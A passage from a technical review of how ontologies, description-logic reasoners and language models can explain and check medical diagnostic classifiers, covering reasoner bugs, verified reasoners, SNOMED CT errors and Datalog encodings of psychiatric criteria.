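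These explanations can still mislead readers about what the classifier uses. In Papi and colleagues' example, a classifier recommends a film if its ratings from critics and the public average at least 5 and it has no famous actors. For one film with top ratings, the best explanation is "cult film and B-movie". Under the mapping, a film is a B-movie if it has a low budget and no famous actors, so a reader may think that the budget mattered. But the budget isn't in the classifier's formula. It is part of the explanation only because the ontology has no separate term for films without famous actors. Similarly, if a medical ontology has a term for a syndrome but not for one of its symptoms, an explanation could make the syndrome's other symptoms look relevant.

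The results so far are theoretical. Checking a proposed explanation is coNP-complete even when inputs have finitely many values and the ontology language is small. The algorithm finds the best explanations by trying every combination of terms that apply to the patient, which is about a million for 20 terms. In *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, Papi plans to extend the method to ontologies that contain constant values, which she considers essential for expressing meaningful knowledge about a field.

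### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the classifier behaves. Under Papi and colleagues' definition, a single input that satisfies the formula but gets a different output proves the explanation wrong. For a large network, developers may be able to test only a sample of inputs.

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) does this for Doctor AI, a network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from the codes recorded at earlier visits. The codes come from ICD-9, an older version of the ICD. The method selects k real patients whose histories are similar to the patient's according to the ICD-9 hierarchy, then creates variants of these histories by deleting groups of related codes, such as all codes for fluid and acid-base disorders. It runs the network on the variants and trains a decision tree, which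 is a branching series of simple tests, to reproduce the network's outputs. The tests that lead to the patient's result form the explanation.

The 2020 study measured fidelity, the tree's agreement with the network on variants the tree was not trained on. For 1,000 patients and k = 10, average fidelity was 0.89 with the ontology and 0.77 without it. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023) reports 0.90 and 0.80 on newer data from the same hospital. In the 2020 study, the advantage almost disappeared at k = 50 (0.79 with the ontology and 0.78 without it). The two versions also create different variants, so if each tree was tested only on variants from its own version, part of the gap may come from easier test cases.

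A second measure, the hit, compares the tree's labels with the network's for the actual patient. It was at least 0.99 for both versions at every k, but a tree that predicted no labels would still get 0.96 if the measure counts all 272 labels the network chooses from. The explanations concern the network's top ten labels, so such a tree would agree with it on the other 262.

High fidelity doesn't prove that the tree and the network use the same information. If two conditions nearly always occur together, the tree may use one and the network the other. A more direct test is to delete the condition named in the explanation from the patient's history and run the network again. If the output doesn't change, either the explanation is wrong or something else in the input was enough to produce the same output.

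A faithful explanation can also describe a poor classifier. In the 2020 study, Doctor AI's top ten labels included 35% of the diagnoses at the next visit, while a list of the most frequent labels from earlier visits included 38%.

### Evidence from clinicians

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, tested Doctor XAI with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. The participants estimated a patient's risk of a heart attack, saw the network's prediction and then estimated the risk again. They did this for one patient with an explanation and for another without. The median shift was 31% of the way towards the network's answer with an explanation and zero without one. Their stated trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two conditions.

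All the predictions in that study were correct, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people reject wrong ones. Explanations may instead make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that persuasive explanations of incorrect advice can create unwarranted trust.

Two studies of explanations that use ontologies measured trust. In *Semantic Explanation for Malaria Diagnosis*, three parasitologists gave a system with an ontology an average trust score of 4.45, against 3.65 for one without, but three raters are too few for a firm conclusion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that when clinicians and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, the clinicians' trust was only slightly higher if their reasons overlapped more with the AI's (a correlation of 0.087).

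None of these studies gave clinicians a justification for a rejected diagnosis. Researchers could test whether justifications help by putting a wrong label in some cases, a false patient fact in others and a false axiom in the rest, then comparing how often clinicians find the error with and without the justification.

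## Whether the checking software can be trusted

The guarantee behind a veto holds only if the reasoner is right when it reports a contradiction. Reasoners are complicated programs, and their developers can make mistakes in the method or the code. Sattler and colleagues require the method to be sound, complete and certain to stop, and failing each requirement affects the check differently.

An unsound reasoner sometimes reports a contradiction where there is none. The checker may then veto a correct diagnosis even though every axiom and patient fact is true. An incomplete reasoner misses some contradictions, so the checker lets through diagnoses that the ontology and the record refute. If a reasoner never stops, the software must stop it at a time limit, and the diagnosis remains unchecked. The software should report this, because a doctor who sees no veto will assume that the diagnosis passed.

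Incompleteness can also cause wrong vetoes, because the checker runs the reasoner more than once. Suppose the reasoner misses a contradiction between BipolarII(p) and ManicHistory(p) when it tests the record alone, but finds it after the checker adds a diagnosis of a broken wrist. The checker will then veto that diagnosis.

### Disagreements between reasoners

Most ontology developers use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and several groups have written reasoners for it. If two reasoners give different answers to the same question about an ontology, at least one of them has a bug. *VEL* (Ileri, Rangarajan et al., 2024) reports that some widely used reasoners disagreed in a 2015 competition, and that the organisers had to determine the correct answers by majority vote.

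Also in 2015, *A Multi-reasoner, Justification-Based Approach to Reasoner Correctness* (Lee, Matentzoglu and colleagues) looked for the bugs behind such disagreements. The researchers ran four reasoners on 212 ontologies from BioPortal, an online library of biomedical ontologies. The process failed on 22 of these, usually because it ran out of time. The reasoners agreed on 181 of the other 190 and disagreed on nine.

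The study compared class hierarchies (which classes are subclasses of which) and involved no patient records, so it doesn't show that 5% of vetoes would be wrong. Some disagreements were also tiny. In one ontology, the reasoners' results differed on only three of about 3,270 subclass relations.

To find out which reasoner was wrong, Lee and colleagues extracted justifications for each disputed conclusion and had every reasoner test them separately. Some reasoners accepted that a justification entailed the conclusion but had failed to derive it from the whole ontology. That is certainly a bug, since adding axioms never invalidates a conclusion. People could also inspect the justifications themselves, about 99% of which had nine axioms or fewer. The errors that Lee and colleagues identified could affect a diagnostic check in both directions:

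| Reasoner | Error | Possible effect on a check |
|---|---|---|
| FaCT++ and JFact | Treated one piece of text as two different values because it had two type labels | Wrong veto |
| JFact | Treated "above 3" and "3 or below" as equivalent conditions | Wrong veto |
| FaCT++ and JFact | Missed subclass axioms that the ontology states outright | Missed contradiction |
| Pellet | Missed conclusions that require combining two roles | Missed contradiction |

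The first error made FaCT++ and JFact report that a class called Decrease could have no members. If a reasoner made the same error about a diagnosis, the checker would reject that diagnosis for every patient. The JFact error could have a similar effect in an ontology that separates two stages of a disease by a laboratory value. If the ontology also states that nobody can be in both stages, a reasoner that treats the stages as equivalent will infer that nobody can be in either.

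The reasoner FaCT++ missed some stated axioms even after its developer had attempted a fix. The fault seemed to be in the connection between FaCT++ and the software library that passes ontologies to it, since the command-line version didn't have the problem. A hospital should therefore test the whole installed system, not just the reasoner.

Majority voting is a poor way to settle disagreements because two programs can share a bug. JFact is a translation of FaCT++ into another programming language, so both can return the same wrong answer. On one ontology they agreed with each other while HermiT and Pellet each gave a different answer, so a vote would have favored FaCT++ and JFact, even though each had at least 270 definite bugs there and HermiT had none. On another ontology the vote would have been tied two to two, and the competition's rules settle ties at random.

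A hospital could run two reasoners with separate code and send a diagnosis to a person if the reasoners disagree. This can't detect cases where both reasoners make the same error. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers worked separately on the same task and their programs still didn't fail independently.

The choice of ontology language probably matters more. OWL has restricted versions that allow faster reasoning, including one based on EL. The four reasoners finished 89 ontologies written in these versions and agreed on all of them. All nine disputed ontologies needed the full language, and eight contained data values such as numbers or text. An ontology that needs only subclass and disjointness axioms between diagnoses can avoid these features, but one with laboratory thresholds can't.

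A veto is easier to check than a pass. Anyone who doubts a veto can give its justification to a different reasoner or work through it by hand. The evidence for a pass would be a model, a situation in which every statement holds. According to Lee and colleagues, the structures that reasoners build internally aren't quite models, and they can be too large for a person to inspect.

### A reasoner with a machine-checked proof

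Tests can find bugs only in the cases that someone tries. Ileri and colleagues instead proved their reasoner, VEL, correct for all inputs. VEL handles EL++, which extends EL with ⊥, classes that contain exactly one named individual, and conditions on numbers and text. They wrote VEL and its proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and used Coq to convert the reasoner into a program that computers can run. For any ontology O and classes C and D, the main theorem is

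$$\text{check}(O, C, D) = \text{true} \iff O \text{ entails } C \sqsubseteq D.$$

Soundness is the left-to-right direction, and completeness is the right-to-left. Coq also requires a proof that every recursive function stops, so the work covers termination too.

VEL's language can express what is needed to veto patient 12's bipolar II label. If {p} is the class containing only the patient, the label becomes {p} ⊑ BipolarII and the recorded episode becomes {p} ⊑ ManicHistory. Together with the second bipolar axiom, these entail {p} ⊑ ⊥, which is a contradiction because {p} contains the patient and ⊥ is the empty class.

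VEL uses an algorithm that Baader, Brandt and Lutz published in 2005 with a proof of correctness. While translating the proof into Coq, Ileri and colleagues found two errors in the part about completeness.

The first error concerns empty classes. The proof groups classes that refer to the same individual, and it assumes that if X belongs with Y and Y with Z, then X belongs with Z. Suppose an ontology states that any patient in bed 4 is Anna and that any patient in bed 4 is Maria. The class "patients in bed 4" then belongs with both Anna and Maria. But Anna and Maria don't belong together, because the bed may be empty, and they can then be different people.

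VEL fixes this by adding an axiom that class C has at least one member when it checks whether C is a subclass of D. This doesn't change the answer, because an empty class is a subclass of every class. The error was in the proof, and Ileri and colleagues leave open whether the 2005 algorithm ever gives a wrong answer.

The second error concerns conditions on numbers and text. To show that a conclusion doesn't follow, the proof constructs a situation in which the conclusion is false, choosing values for attributes such as age or name. One step ensured that the values chosen for numerical attributes met no unwanted numerical conditions, but it didn't rule out unwanted conditions of other types. A later step relied on both being ruled out, so Ileri and colleagues proved a stronger version of the earlier step. They also changed one of the rules that simplify axioms, because their proof that the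 program stops didn't work with the original rule.

The proof took about 17,000 lines of code, roughly eleven for each line of definitions. The program is also very slow, taking between 4 seconds and 46 minutes on random ontologies with 20 class names and a few dozen axioms. VEL in this form therefore couldn't handle a terminology as large as SNOMED CT. Ileri and colleagues chose a data structure that made the proof simpler but causes much of the delay, because each update adds a layer that later lookups have to pass through. They leave a faster version to future work.

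The proof also doesn't cover the whole program. VEL uses unverified code to decide whether conditions on data values (numbers and text) can be true together. Eight of the nine ontologies on which Lee and colleagues' reasoners disagreed contained data values. The conversion from Coq replaces whole numbers of any size with 64-bit numbers, which could in principle overflow.

### Checking a proof of each answer

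Developers can also keep a fast reasoner and check its answers one at a time. As Ileri and colleagues describe, Baader, Koopmann and Tinelli (2020) did this for ELK. Their software extracts a certificate, a formal proof of one answer, and passes it to a separate program that checks every step. For patient 12, the certificate would start from the label, the recorded episode and the bipolar II axiom, and derive {p} ⊑ ⊥. If a bug made ELK report a false contradiction, the proof would contain a faulty step and the checking program would reject it.

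Certificates take extra time and memory for every answer, and Ileri and colleagues note that this system doesn't support conditions on numbers or text. The system also certifies only the conclusions that ELK derives, so if ELK misses a contradiction, there is no proof to check. Certificates therefore protect against wrong vetoes but not against wrong diagnoses that pass, whereas VEL's theorem covers both.

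For a large terminology, certificates still look more practical than VEL. The software would need them only for vetoes, which made up 34 of the 1,000 diagnoses in the earlier invented example.

Neither method tests whether the ontology is medically correct. Given the four statements about the human heart, VEL would validly deduce that nobody has situs inversus, and a certificate for that conclusion would have no faulty step. The same is true if someone has entered a false patient fact.

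### A neural network that predicts consistency

In *GLaMoR*, Mücke and Scherp (2025) replace the reasoner with a neural network that predicts whether an ontology is consistent. They divided BioPortal ontologies into smaller modules and created faulty copies by adding axioms that complete one of 14 patterns of modelling error. They then trained a graph language model, which processes text together with the links between its parts, to distinguish the faulty copies from the originals.

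The best version was right for 95.13% of the test modules. After four and a half hours of training, it checked all of them in 18 minutes, while the reasoner HermiT took 122 hours.

However, most of the faulty modules aren't necessarily inconsistent in the sense that matters for a veto. Of the 4,169 in the dataset, 1,412 contain a cycle in which A is a subclass of B, B of C, and C of A, which only means that the three classes have the same members. Another 1,467 contain two classes that are both equivalent and disjoint, which is consistent as long as both are empty. Only 51 contain a pattern that mentions an individual and is contradictory by itself, though other modules may be inconsistent because of their remaining content. Mücke and Scherp list HermiT's accuracy as 100%, which is hard to reconcile with these labels, because a correct reasoner would accept a cycle.

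The 95% therefore mainly measures how well the network recognises certain modelling errors. Recognising these errors could still help developers, who want to find classes that can't have members before anyone uses the ontology. Mücke and Scherp also tested the network on error patterns left out of its training data. When they left out the most difficult family, the share of faulty modules it detected fell from 94% to 84%.

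Even if the network checked diagnoses as accurately as it classified these modules, many of its vetoes would be wrong. Half the modules in the study were faulty, but contradictions between a diagnosis and a record are much rarer. Suppose 25 of 1,000 diagnoses contradict the ontology and the record. At the study's error rates, the network would flag about 24 of those 25, along with about 37 of the 975 that involve no contradiction. About six in ten of its vetoes would therefore be wrong.

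A hospital could use such a network as a filter and run a reasoner only on the 61 flagged diagnoses. The reasoner would clear the 37 false alarms and supply a justification for each of the other 24. The filter would avoid 939 reasoner runs but would miss one or two contradictions.

The network's input is also limited to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and the whole ontology has to fit. This limit excluded over 3,000 of the 7,505 original modules. A large terminology would have to be split into pieces, and no network could detect a contradiction between statements that never appear in the same piece.

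### Language models as checkers

*Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models can detect inconsistency in DL-Lite, a family of small description logics. Each pair of test cases consisted of a minimal inconsistent set of axioms and a consistent version made by deleting one axiom at random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 95% of the time on 29 pairs from an economics ontology, but its accuracy works out at 66% on 38 pairs from a more complex ontology.

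The models had particular trouble with the rule that if everything in A is in B, and C is disjoint from B, then C is disjoint from A. Under this rule, the two bipolar axioms entail that nobody has both types of the disorder. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these percentages probably understate what current ones can do. But the test was easier than checking a real record, because each inconsistent set contained only the axioms needed for the contradiction. Even perfect accuracy on a test wouldn't prove that a model will be right about the next patient.

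Language models can also compare free text, such as "haven't slept properly since March", directly with a diagnostic criterion, while a reasoner needs someone to translate the text into patient facts first. In *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025) use this ability to diagnose depression from conversations between patients and clinicians. Their criteria come from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders.

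Yuan and colleagues give each diagnosis a confidence score with two parts. For the knowledge attribution score (KAS), a language model splits the reasoning behind the diagnosis into separate claims, and the system compares each claim with statements from the DSM-5. A supported claim adds up to 2 points, a plausible extension adds up to 1, and a contradictory claim subtracts up to 1. The system adds up the points and converts the total s into a number between 0 and 1:

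$$\text{KAS} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The logic consistency score (LCS) ranges from 0, for reasoning that contradicts the DSM-5's diagnostic logic, to 3, for reasoning and a conclusion that are fully correct. The overall score is

$$\lambda \cdot \text{KAS} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \frac{\text{LCS}}{3}.$$

With λ = 0.5, a diagnosis that contradicts the DSM-5's logic can still score almost 0.5. Yuan and colleagues chose λ = 0.75, which raises this limit to almost 0.75. Four well-supported claims worth 1.6 points each give a score of 0.749, even if the patient doesn't meet the criteria for the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis with faultless logic scores only 0.625 if the system finds no support for its individual claims, so it ranks below the contradictory one.

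In Yuan and colleagues' example, the model diagnosed major depressive disorder in a patient with only four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. The LCS is 0, the KAS is 0.582 and the overall score is 0.291, which matches λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.75, the overall score would be 0.437.

They chose 0.75 partly because it gave a high average score with little variation, but a high average doesn't show that the score separates correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Correct diagnoses did score higher in their tests. However, GPT-4o-mini had generated the reference diagnoses by applying DSM-5 criteria to symptoms that experts had marked, so the tests partly measure agreement between language models. A checker meant to enforce the criteria should reject any diagnosis with an LCS of 0, whatever its KAS.

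Yuan and colleagues wrote each disorder's criteria as an executable function that specifies the required number of symptoms, the core symptoms and the exclusions. But they prompt a language model to work through these rules, and it can miscount symptoms or skip an exclusion, so its check is not equivalent to a reasoner rejecting a diagnosis. An ordinary program would apply the same rules to a given list of symptoms without these errors, provided someone had written the rules correctly.

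*Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model checks its own judgement. The system labels symptoms in sentences from Reddit posts and doesn't diagnose patients. One network proposes a symptom for a sentence, such as a sleep problem. The language model then receives the sentence, the post and a definition based on the DSM-5. In a single call, it judges whether the symptom is present and checks that judgement against the definition.

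The definition gives the model an explicit standard, and a single call is cheaper than two. But the judgement and the check come from the same reading of the sentence. If the model reads "I couldn't sleep last year" as a current problem, it will probably compare a current sleep problem with the definition and find that it fits. A second model might misread the sentence too, but its answer wouldn't depend on what the first model wrote.

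Developers can use a language model to read free text and still check the labels with a reasoner. For patient 12, the language model could propose the fact ManicHistory(p) from the notes, and the reasoner could then test the bipolar II label against it. If the language model has misread the notes, the false fact will appear in the justification for the veto, where a doctor can compare it with what the patient said.

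## Diagnostic criteria that are missing or wrongly encoded

A reasoner can reject a diagnosis only based on axioms that someone has written, so even error-free software can't make up for a missing or wrong criterion. Some criteria are missing because nobody added them to the ontology, and others because its language can't express them.

### Why basic EL never rejects a diagnosis

The proof that basic EL can't express a contradiction uses the single-object situation described earlier and the definition of EL in *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018). A class expression in EL is ⊤ (the class of everything), a class name, C ⊓ D, or ∃r.C (everything that the role r links to some member of C). Axioms have the form C ⊑ D, and facts have the form C(a) or r(a, b).

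In this situation, the object is in every named class, every role links it to itself, and every name, whether of a patient or an episode, refers to it. The object then belongs to every class expression:

- It belongs to ⊤ and to every named class by construction.
- If it belongs to both C and D, it also belongs to C ⊓ D.
- If it belongs to C, it also belongs to ∃r.C, because r links it to itself.

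Any EL ontology, with any patient facts, has a model containing a single object that belongs to every class and has every relation to itself. Any two expressions C and D then have that object as their only member, so every axiom C ⊑ D is true, and so is every fact. *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete* (2019) therefore describes the consistency problem for EL as trivial.

A proposed diagnosis is also an EL fact, so it can't cause an inconsistency either. With such an ontology, a checker would pass bipolar II for a patient with ten recorded manic episodes. Because the checker would never issue a veto, a hospital that counted only vetoes might conclude that its classifier was performing very well.

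The proof fails as soon as the ontology contains the bipolar II axiom, because the single object can't belong to ⊥. Axioms and facts that don't mention ⊥ are always consistent with one another, so every justification for a veto in EL with ⊥ contains at least one axiom that mentions ⊥. Even in an ontology with 300,000 subclass axioms, if only five axioms mention ⊥, every veto depends on at least one of those five.

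### The debate over disjointness in SNOMED CT

In *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, Wei and Bodenreider (2010) explain that SNOMED CT used EL at the time, so the reasoner would accept a class that an editor had placed under both procedure and body structure, even though nothing can be both.

SNOMED International, which maintains the terminology, later considered adding disjointness axioms. Its *A development path towards an OWL-based SNOMED CT* assesses the features of OWL 2 EL, the version of the Web Ontology Language based on EL, using the work of a group that met in December 2014. OWL 2 EL allows disjointness axioms, but the assessment rates them "not needed" because they mainly enforce constraints that quality-assurance software can check better. Disjointness axioms would become necessary if SNOMED CT adopted negation or "only".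 The assessment rates both as desirable, but warns that "only" would make computing the class hierarchy much slower.

SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT OWL2 EL Logic Profile* includes notes from an April 2017 meeting at which one participant wanted disjointness axioms because they would expose inconsistencies, and expected SNOMED CT to contain a number of these. Another pointed out that even the top-level hierarchies might overlap, since some substances are also products. The notes recommend leaving negation out because adding it would be too large and complex a change.

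The 2014 argument makes sense for maintaining a terminology but is weaker for checking diagnoses. Quality-assurance software can find a misplaced class before a release, but it never processes a patient's record, so it can't detect that a label contradicts a past episode. Detecting such a contradiction requires the disjointness axiom to be available when the patient's data arrives.

Overlapping hierarchies are a concern for diagnostic checks too. An axiom that wrongly makes two kinds of disorder disjoint could rule out a diagnosis for every patient, just as the false axiom about the heart ruled out situs inversus.

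SNOMED CT's rules may have changed since these discussions, so anyone building a checker should look at the current release. A hospital could also keep its own disjointness axioms in a separate file. It should then test each diagnosis against the combined ontology before using it on patients.

### Errors that cause no contradiction

Disjointness axioms would not have exposed either of the two errors that Wei and Bodenreider investigated in the July 2009 release of SNOMED CT. In the first, the terminology listed "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample" side by side, although a specialist judged the amputation specimen to be a kind of excision sample. The missing subclass axiom caused no contradiction for the reasoner to detect. The reasoner also couldn't derive the relation, because SNOMED CT defined each specimen by the procedure that produced it but did not list amputation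 as a kind of excision. When Wei and Bodenreider added the missing axiom about procedures, the reasoner derived the relation between the specimens.

The second error was a duplicate. SNOMED CT had both "leukocyte specimen" and "white blood cell sample", although leukocytes are white blood cells. Only "white blood cell sample" had a full definition, one that gives sufficient conditions for membership, so the reasoner couldn't infer that the two were equivalent until "leukocyte specimen" had one too. A specialist had found both errors by reviewing small groups of similar terms.

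Errors also affected some of the most common diseases. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) examined the SNOMED CT hierarchies above a list of frequently used clinical problems. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen. It did not classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischemic heart disease (heart disease caused by poor blood supply). Most of the errors were systematic, and some came from the way SNOMED CT represented anatomy. Rector and colleagues described the study as preliminary, but concluded that they couldn't use the hierarchies in their two applications without significant changes.

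Both errors could cause wrong results in a checker that has the necessary disjointness axioms. If a patient's record rules out abdominal disease, the diabetes error makes the checker reject a correct diabetes diagnosis. If another record rules out ischemic heart disease, the checker accepts a wrong label of "heart attack" because the ontology doesn't connect the two.

The blog post *it seems snomed ct has few issues that* (2011) reprints the conclusions of *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, by Rector and colleagues. An anonymous commenter replied that the maintainers already had the heart attack problem on their list, and that logical definitions make such errors detectable, whereas in other terminologies they stay hidden. Another comment attributed slow repairs to the need for international agreement and a worldwide shortage of people with the right skills. Rector and colleagues also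 wanted to keep the description logic, since correcting one root error usually repairs similar errors elsewhere.

Many errors remained more than a decade later. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 812 missing subclass relations that specialists had confirmed in versions from 2015 to 2022. The September 2023 US edition had fixed 368 of them. The paper then measured how 407 of the others, along with 48 wrong relations, affected searches of American health records.

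A search for patients with "arthritis of knee" found 47,552 people, but it would have found 660,907 if SNOMED CT had listed osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee. SNOMED CT also wrongly listed "finding of thought content" under "disturbance in content of thought". A search for the disturbance returned 212,681 patients, all but 8 of them only because of this error. Some errors have little effect on search results, such as a missing relation about infected blisters that would have added 77 patients to 29,808.

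Hao and colleagues studied searches, but a reasoner uses the same relations to check diagnoses. If an axiom excludes people with disturbed thought content from some diagnosis, the wrong relation could make the reasoner reject that diagnosis because of a neutral note about a patient's thoughts. There are probably thousands of such errors. One program proposed 3,228 missing relations in the March 2022 version, and a physician confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, which suggests that this program alone found nearly 2,900 real errors.

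A term can also have the right name but an incomplete definition. In *Scrutinizing the axiomatic basis of SNOMED CT*, Rodrigues, Schulz and Rector matched terms from the 2017 release of SNOMED CT to classes in two chapters of a draft of ICD-11, then compared each term's axioms with the meaning of the matching class. The axioms did not capture that meaning for 138 of 364 matches (38%) in the circulatory chapter and 150 of 424 (35%) in the digestive chapter. The exact percentages are uncertain because a different master's student did the comparison for each chapter, with the same expert supervising both.

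One of the affected terms is essential hypertension, high blood pressure that no other disease has caused. Its SNOMED CT axioms included the raised blood pressure but not the absence of another cause. A checker that used them would accept this label for a patient whose record lists kidney disease as the cause.

SNOMED CT's language had no negation, so Rodrigues and colleagues suggest stating positively that the disease process is "spontaneous". To rule out the wrong label, the ontology would also need an axiom that no spontaneous disease is caused by another disease, which again requires ⊥.

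### What diagnostic manuals require

The bipolar axioms are unusually simple for psychiatric criteria. For schizophrenia, ICD-11 lists seven symptoms, (a) to (g). As Kim and Wang quote the manual, a patient must have at least two of them most of the time for a month or more, including at least one of the first four. EL can express some requirements of this kind better than others:

| Requirement | Example | Can EL express it? |
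|---|---|---|
| Required episode | Bipolar I requires a manic or mixed episode | Yes, even in basic EL |
| Exclusion | Bipolar II excludes manic and mixed episodes | Only with ⊥ |
| Count | Schizophrenia requires two of seven symptoms | Only by listing combinations |
| Duration | Schizophrenia requires a month or more | Only with an extension for numbers, or if a program compares the dates first |
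| Clinical judgement | Symptoms are present "most of the time" | No, someone has to enter the answer as a fact |

OWL 2 EL has no way to count, but an ontology can list the combinations that meet the requirement. For example, if a single episode includes symptoms (a) and (e), an axiom can place it in the class of episodes with enough symptoms:

Episode ⊓ ∃includes.SymptomA ⊓ ∃includes.SymptomE ⊑ EnoughSymptoms

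A rule that requires two of seven symptoms, including at least one of the first four, takes 18 axioms, one for each qualifying pair. Seven symptoms form 21 pairs, but three of these contain none of the first four. A rule that requires five of nine symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms, would take 105 axioms. Each axiom should require the symptoms to occur in the same episode, because otherwise one symptom from 2015 and another from 2024 would count as a pair.

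These axioms can show that a patient meets the requirement, but a veto has to show that the patient doesn't meet it. The natural axiom would be that everyone with schizophrenia has had one of the 18 pairs, which needs an "or" that EL lacks. EL with ⊥ offers a way around this if the ontology has a class for the recorded absence of each symptom, such as NoA for patients who don't have symptom (a). A patient fails the count if the first four symptoms are all absent or if at least six of the seven are absent. The first case takes one axiom:

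Schizophrenia ⊓ NoA ⊓ NoB ⊓ NoC ⊓ NoD ⊑ ⊥

Four more axioms cover patients whose only symptom is one of the first four. Each allows one of these symptoms and lists the other six as absent. So five axioms are enough for the veto, compared with 18 for the positive conclusion.

These axioms have no effect unless someone has recorded that at least four symptoms are absent. Clinicians who write notes in their own words seldom list all the symptoms a patient doesn't have. An open-world checker will therefore rarely reject a diagnosis of schizophrenia for lack of symptoms, even if the ontology contains the complete rule.

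*MENTALBENCH* (2026) presents MentalKG, a large encoding of such criteria that covers 23 DSM-5 disorders. Two experts helped build it, and a psychiatrist compared the encoded criteria with the manual. Each disorder is encoded with its required symptoms, a minimum number of symptoms and a duration. Another 87 entries contain rules for distinguishing disorders with similar symptoms. For example, distinguishing schizoaffective disorder from major depressive disorder requires knowing whether the psychotic symptoms have lasted at least two weeks on their own.

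MentalKG is a knowledge graph, a network of items with links between them, and it stores these conditions as attributes of the items. A description logic reasoner won't count symptoms just because an attribute gives the minimum number as 5. Developers would need to translate the attribute into axioms like those above or write an ordinary program that applies it.

### Programs that encode the ICD-11 criteria

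Kim and Wang asked three language models to translate ICD-11's criteria for bipolar I, bipolar II, single episode depressive disorder and recurrent depressive disorder into Datalog programs. Each prompt included a hand-written program for schizophrenia as an example. Kim and Wang then ran the programs on their 30 made-up patients and compared the results with the diagnoses that the same models gave directly.

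| Model | Correct when diagnosing directly | Correct when running the model's program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30, plus 4 partly correct |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The four partly correct answers gave both types of bipolar disorder. Newer models would probably write better programs, but the mistakes show how an encoding can go wrong.

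GPT-4o's program used only the patient's past episodes in its final rules. The manual refers to a "history of" certain episodes, and the program applied this literally, whereas a clinician would also count a current episode. All eight of the program's errors concern patients whose current symptoms amount to a mood episode. Gemini's program instead ignored past episodes. Kim and Wang suspect that it followed the schizophrenia example too closely, since that example doesn't use past episodes either.

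Llama's program applied an arbitrary threshold to the number of symptoms and did not distinguish core symptoms from others. It diagnosed 25 of the 30 patients with bipolar I. Nine patients have bipolar I, so a program that diagnosed everyone with it would also have scored 9.

The two bipolar axioms would not have caught any of the eight errors made by GPT-4o's program. The program gave no diagnosis for four patients, so a consistency check would have nothing to test. It gave the other four a depressive disorder, which neither axiom mentions.

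Kim and Wang then corrected GPT-4o's program by hand. One problem was its definition of a mixed episode, which required both a manic and a depressive episode. ICD-11 defines mixed episodes by their own symptoms, and symptoms that fit a mixed episode better don't count as a manic or depressive one. Adding only this exclusion would have made the definitions of manic and mixed episodes depend on each other. Kim and Wang rewrote the definition and added rules to count core and other symptoms, which took 47 new lines and, in their view, considerable expertise. Making the program consider current episodes took only 10 new lines. The program grew from 107 lines to 154 and then gave the expected answer for all 30 patients.

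Kim and Wang took the expected answers from another Datalog program, which they had written themselves for the same criteria and checked against the manual. The perfect score therefore means that two programs for the same rules agree on 30 cases. This is a reasonable test of whether the program follows the manual, but it doesn't measure how often the diagnoses would be right for real patients. They also made the corrections themselves and report no results for a separate group of patients, so the score may overstate how well the corrected program would do on new cases.

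Patient 20 illustrates the difference. The patient has had delusions for 4.1 weeks, passivity experiences (such as feeling that someone else controls one's actions) for 3.7 weeks and disorganised behaviour for 3.9 weeks. The only past condition is one depressive episode. The expected answer is single episode depressive disorder, because the study covers only four mood disorders and this is the one that fits the history. A psychiatrist would probably consider a psychotic disorder first. All three language models gave no diagnosis when asked directly, and the study counts these responses as three errors.

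### When a missing record counts as "no"

Kim and Wang's example program sets the count of core symptoms to 0 when the record lists none, and gives the diagnosis only if the count is at least 1. A patient whose core symptoms nobody recorded therefore gets the same result as a patient who has none. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) says this closed-world reading is known as "negation as failure" in Datalog.

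Suppose a hospital uses such a program to check a classifier and vetoes every label that the program doesn't derive. Patient 28 has single episode depressive disorder, with five recorded symptoms, including the core symptoms of depressed mood and loss of interest. If those two had appeared only in a psychiatrist's letter that nobody entered into the system, the program would count no core symptoms and give no diagnosis, and the hospital would veto a correct label. The stated reason, "core symptoms: 0", would look like a finding about the patient even though it came from a gap in the record.

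Losing a single symptom would also remove patient 28's diagnosis, because ICD-11 requires at least five symptoms for a depressive episode and the patient has exactly five. One of them, low self-worth, has lasted exactly the required two weeks, so recording even a slightly shorter duration would remove the diagnosis.

A gap in the record can also produce a wrong diagnosis. Patient 3 has had two mixed episodes and now has symptoms of both a depressive and a hypomanic episode. The correct diagnosis is bipolar I. If the two mixed episodes are missing from the record, the program would switch to bipolar II, because its closed-world criteria for that diagnosis are a depressive episode, a hypomanic episode and no recorded manic or mixed one. An open-world reasoner with the two bipolar axioms would accept either label.

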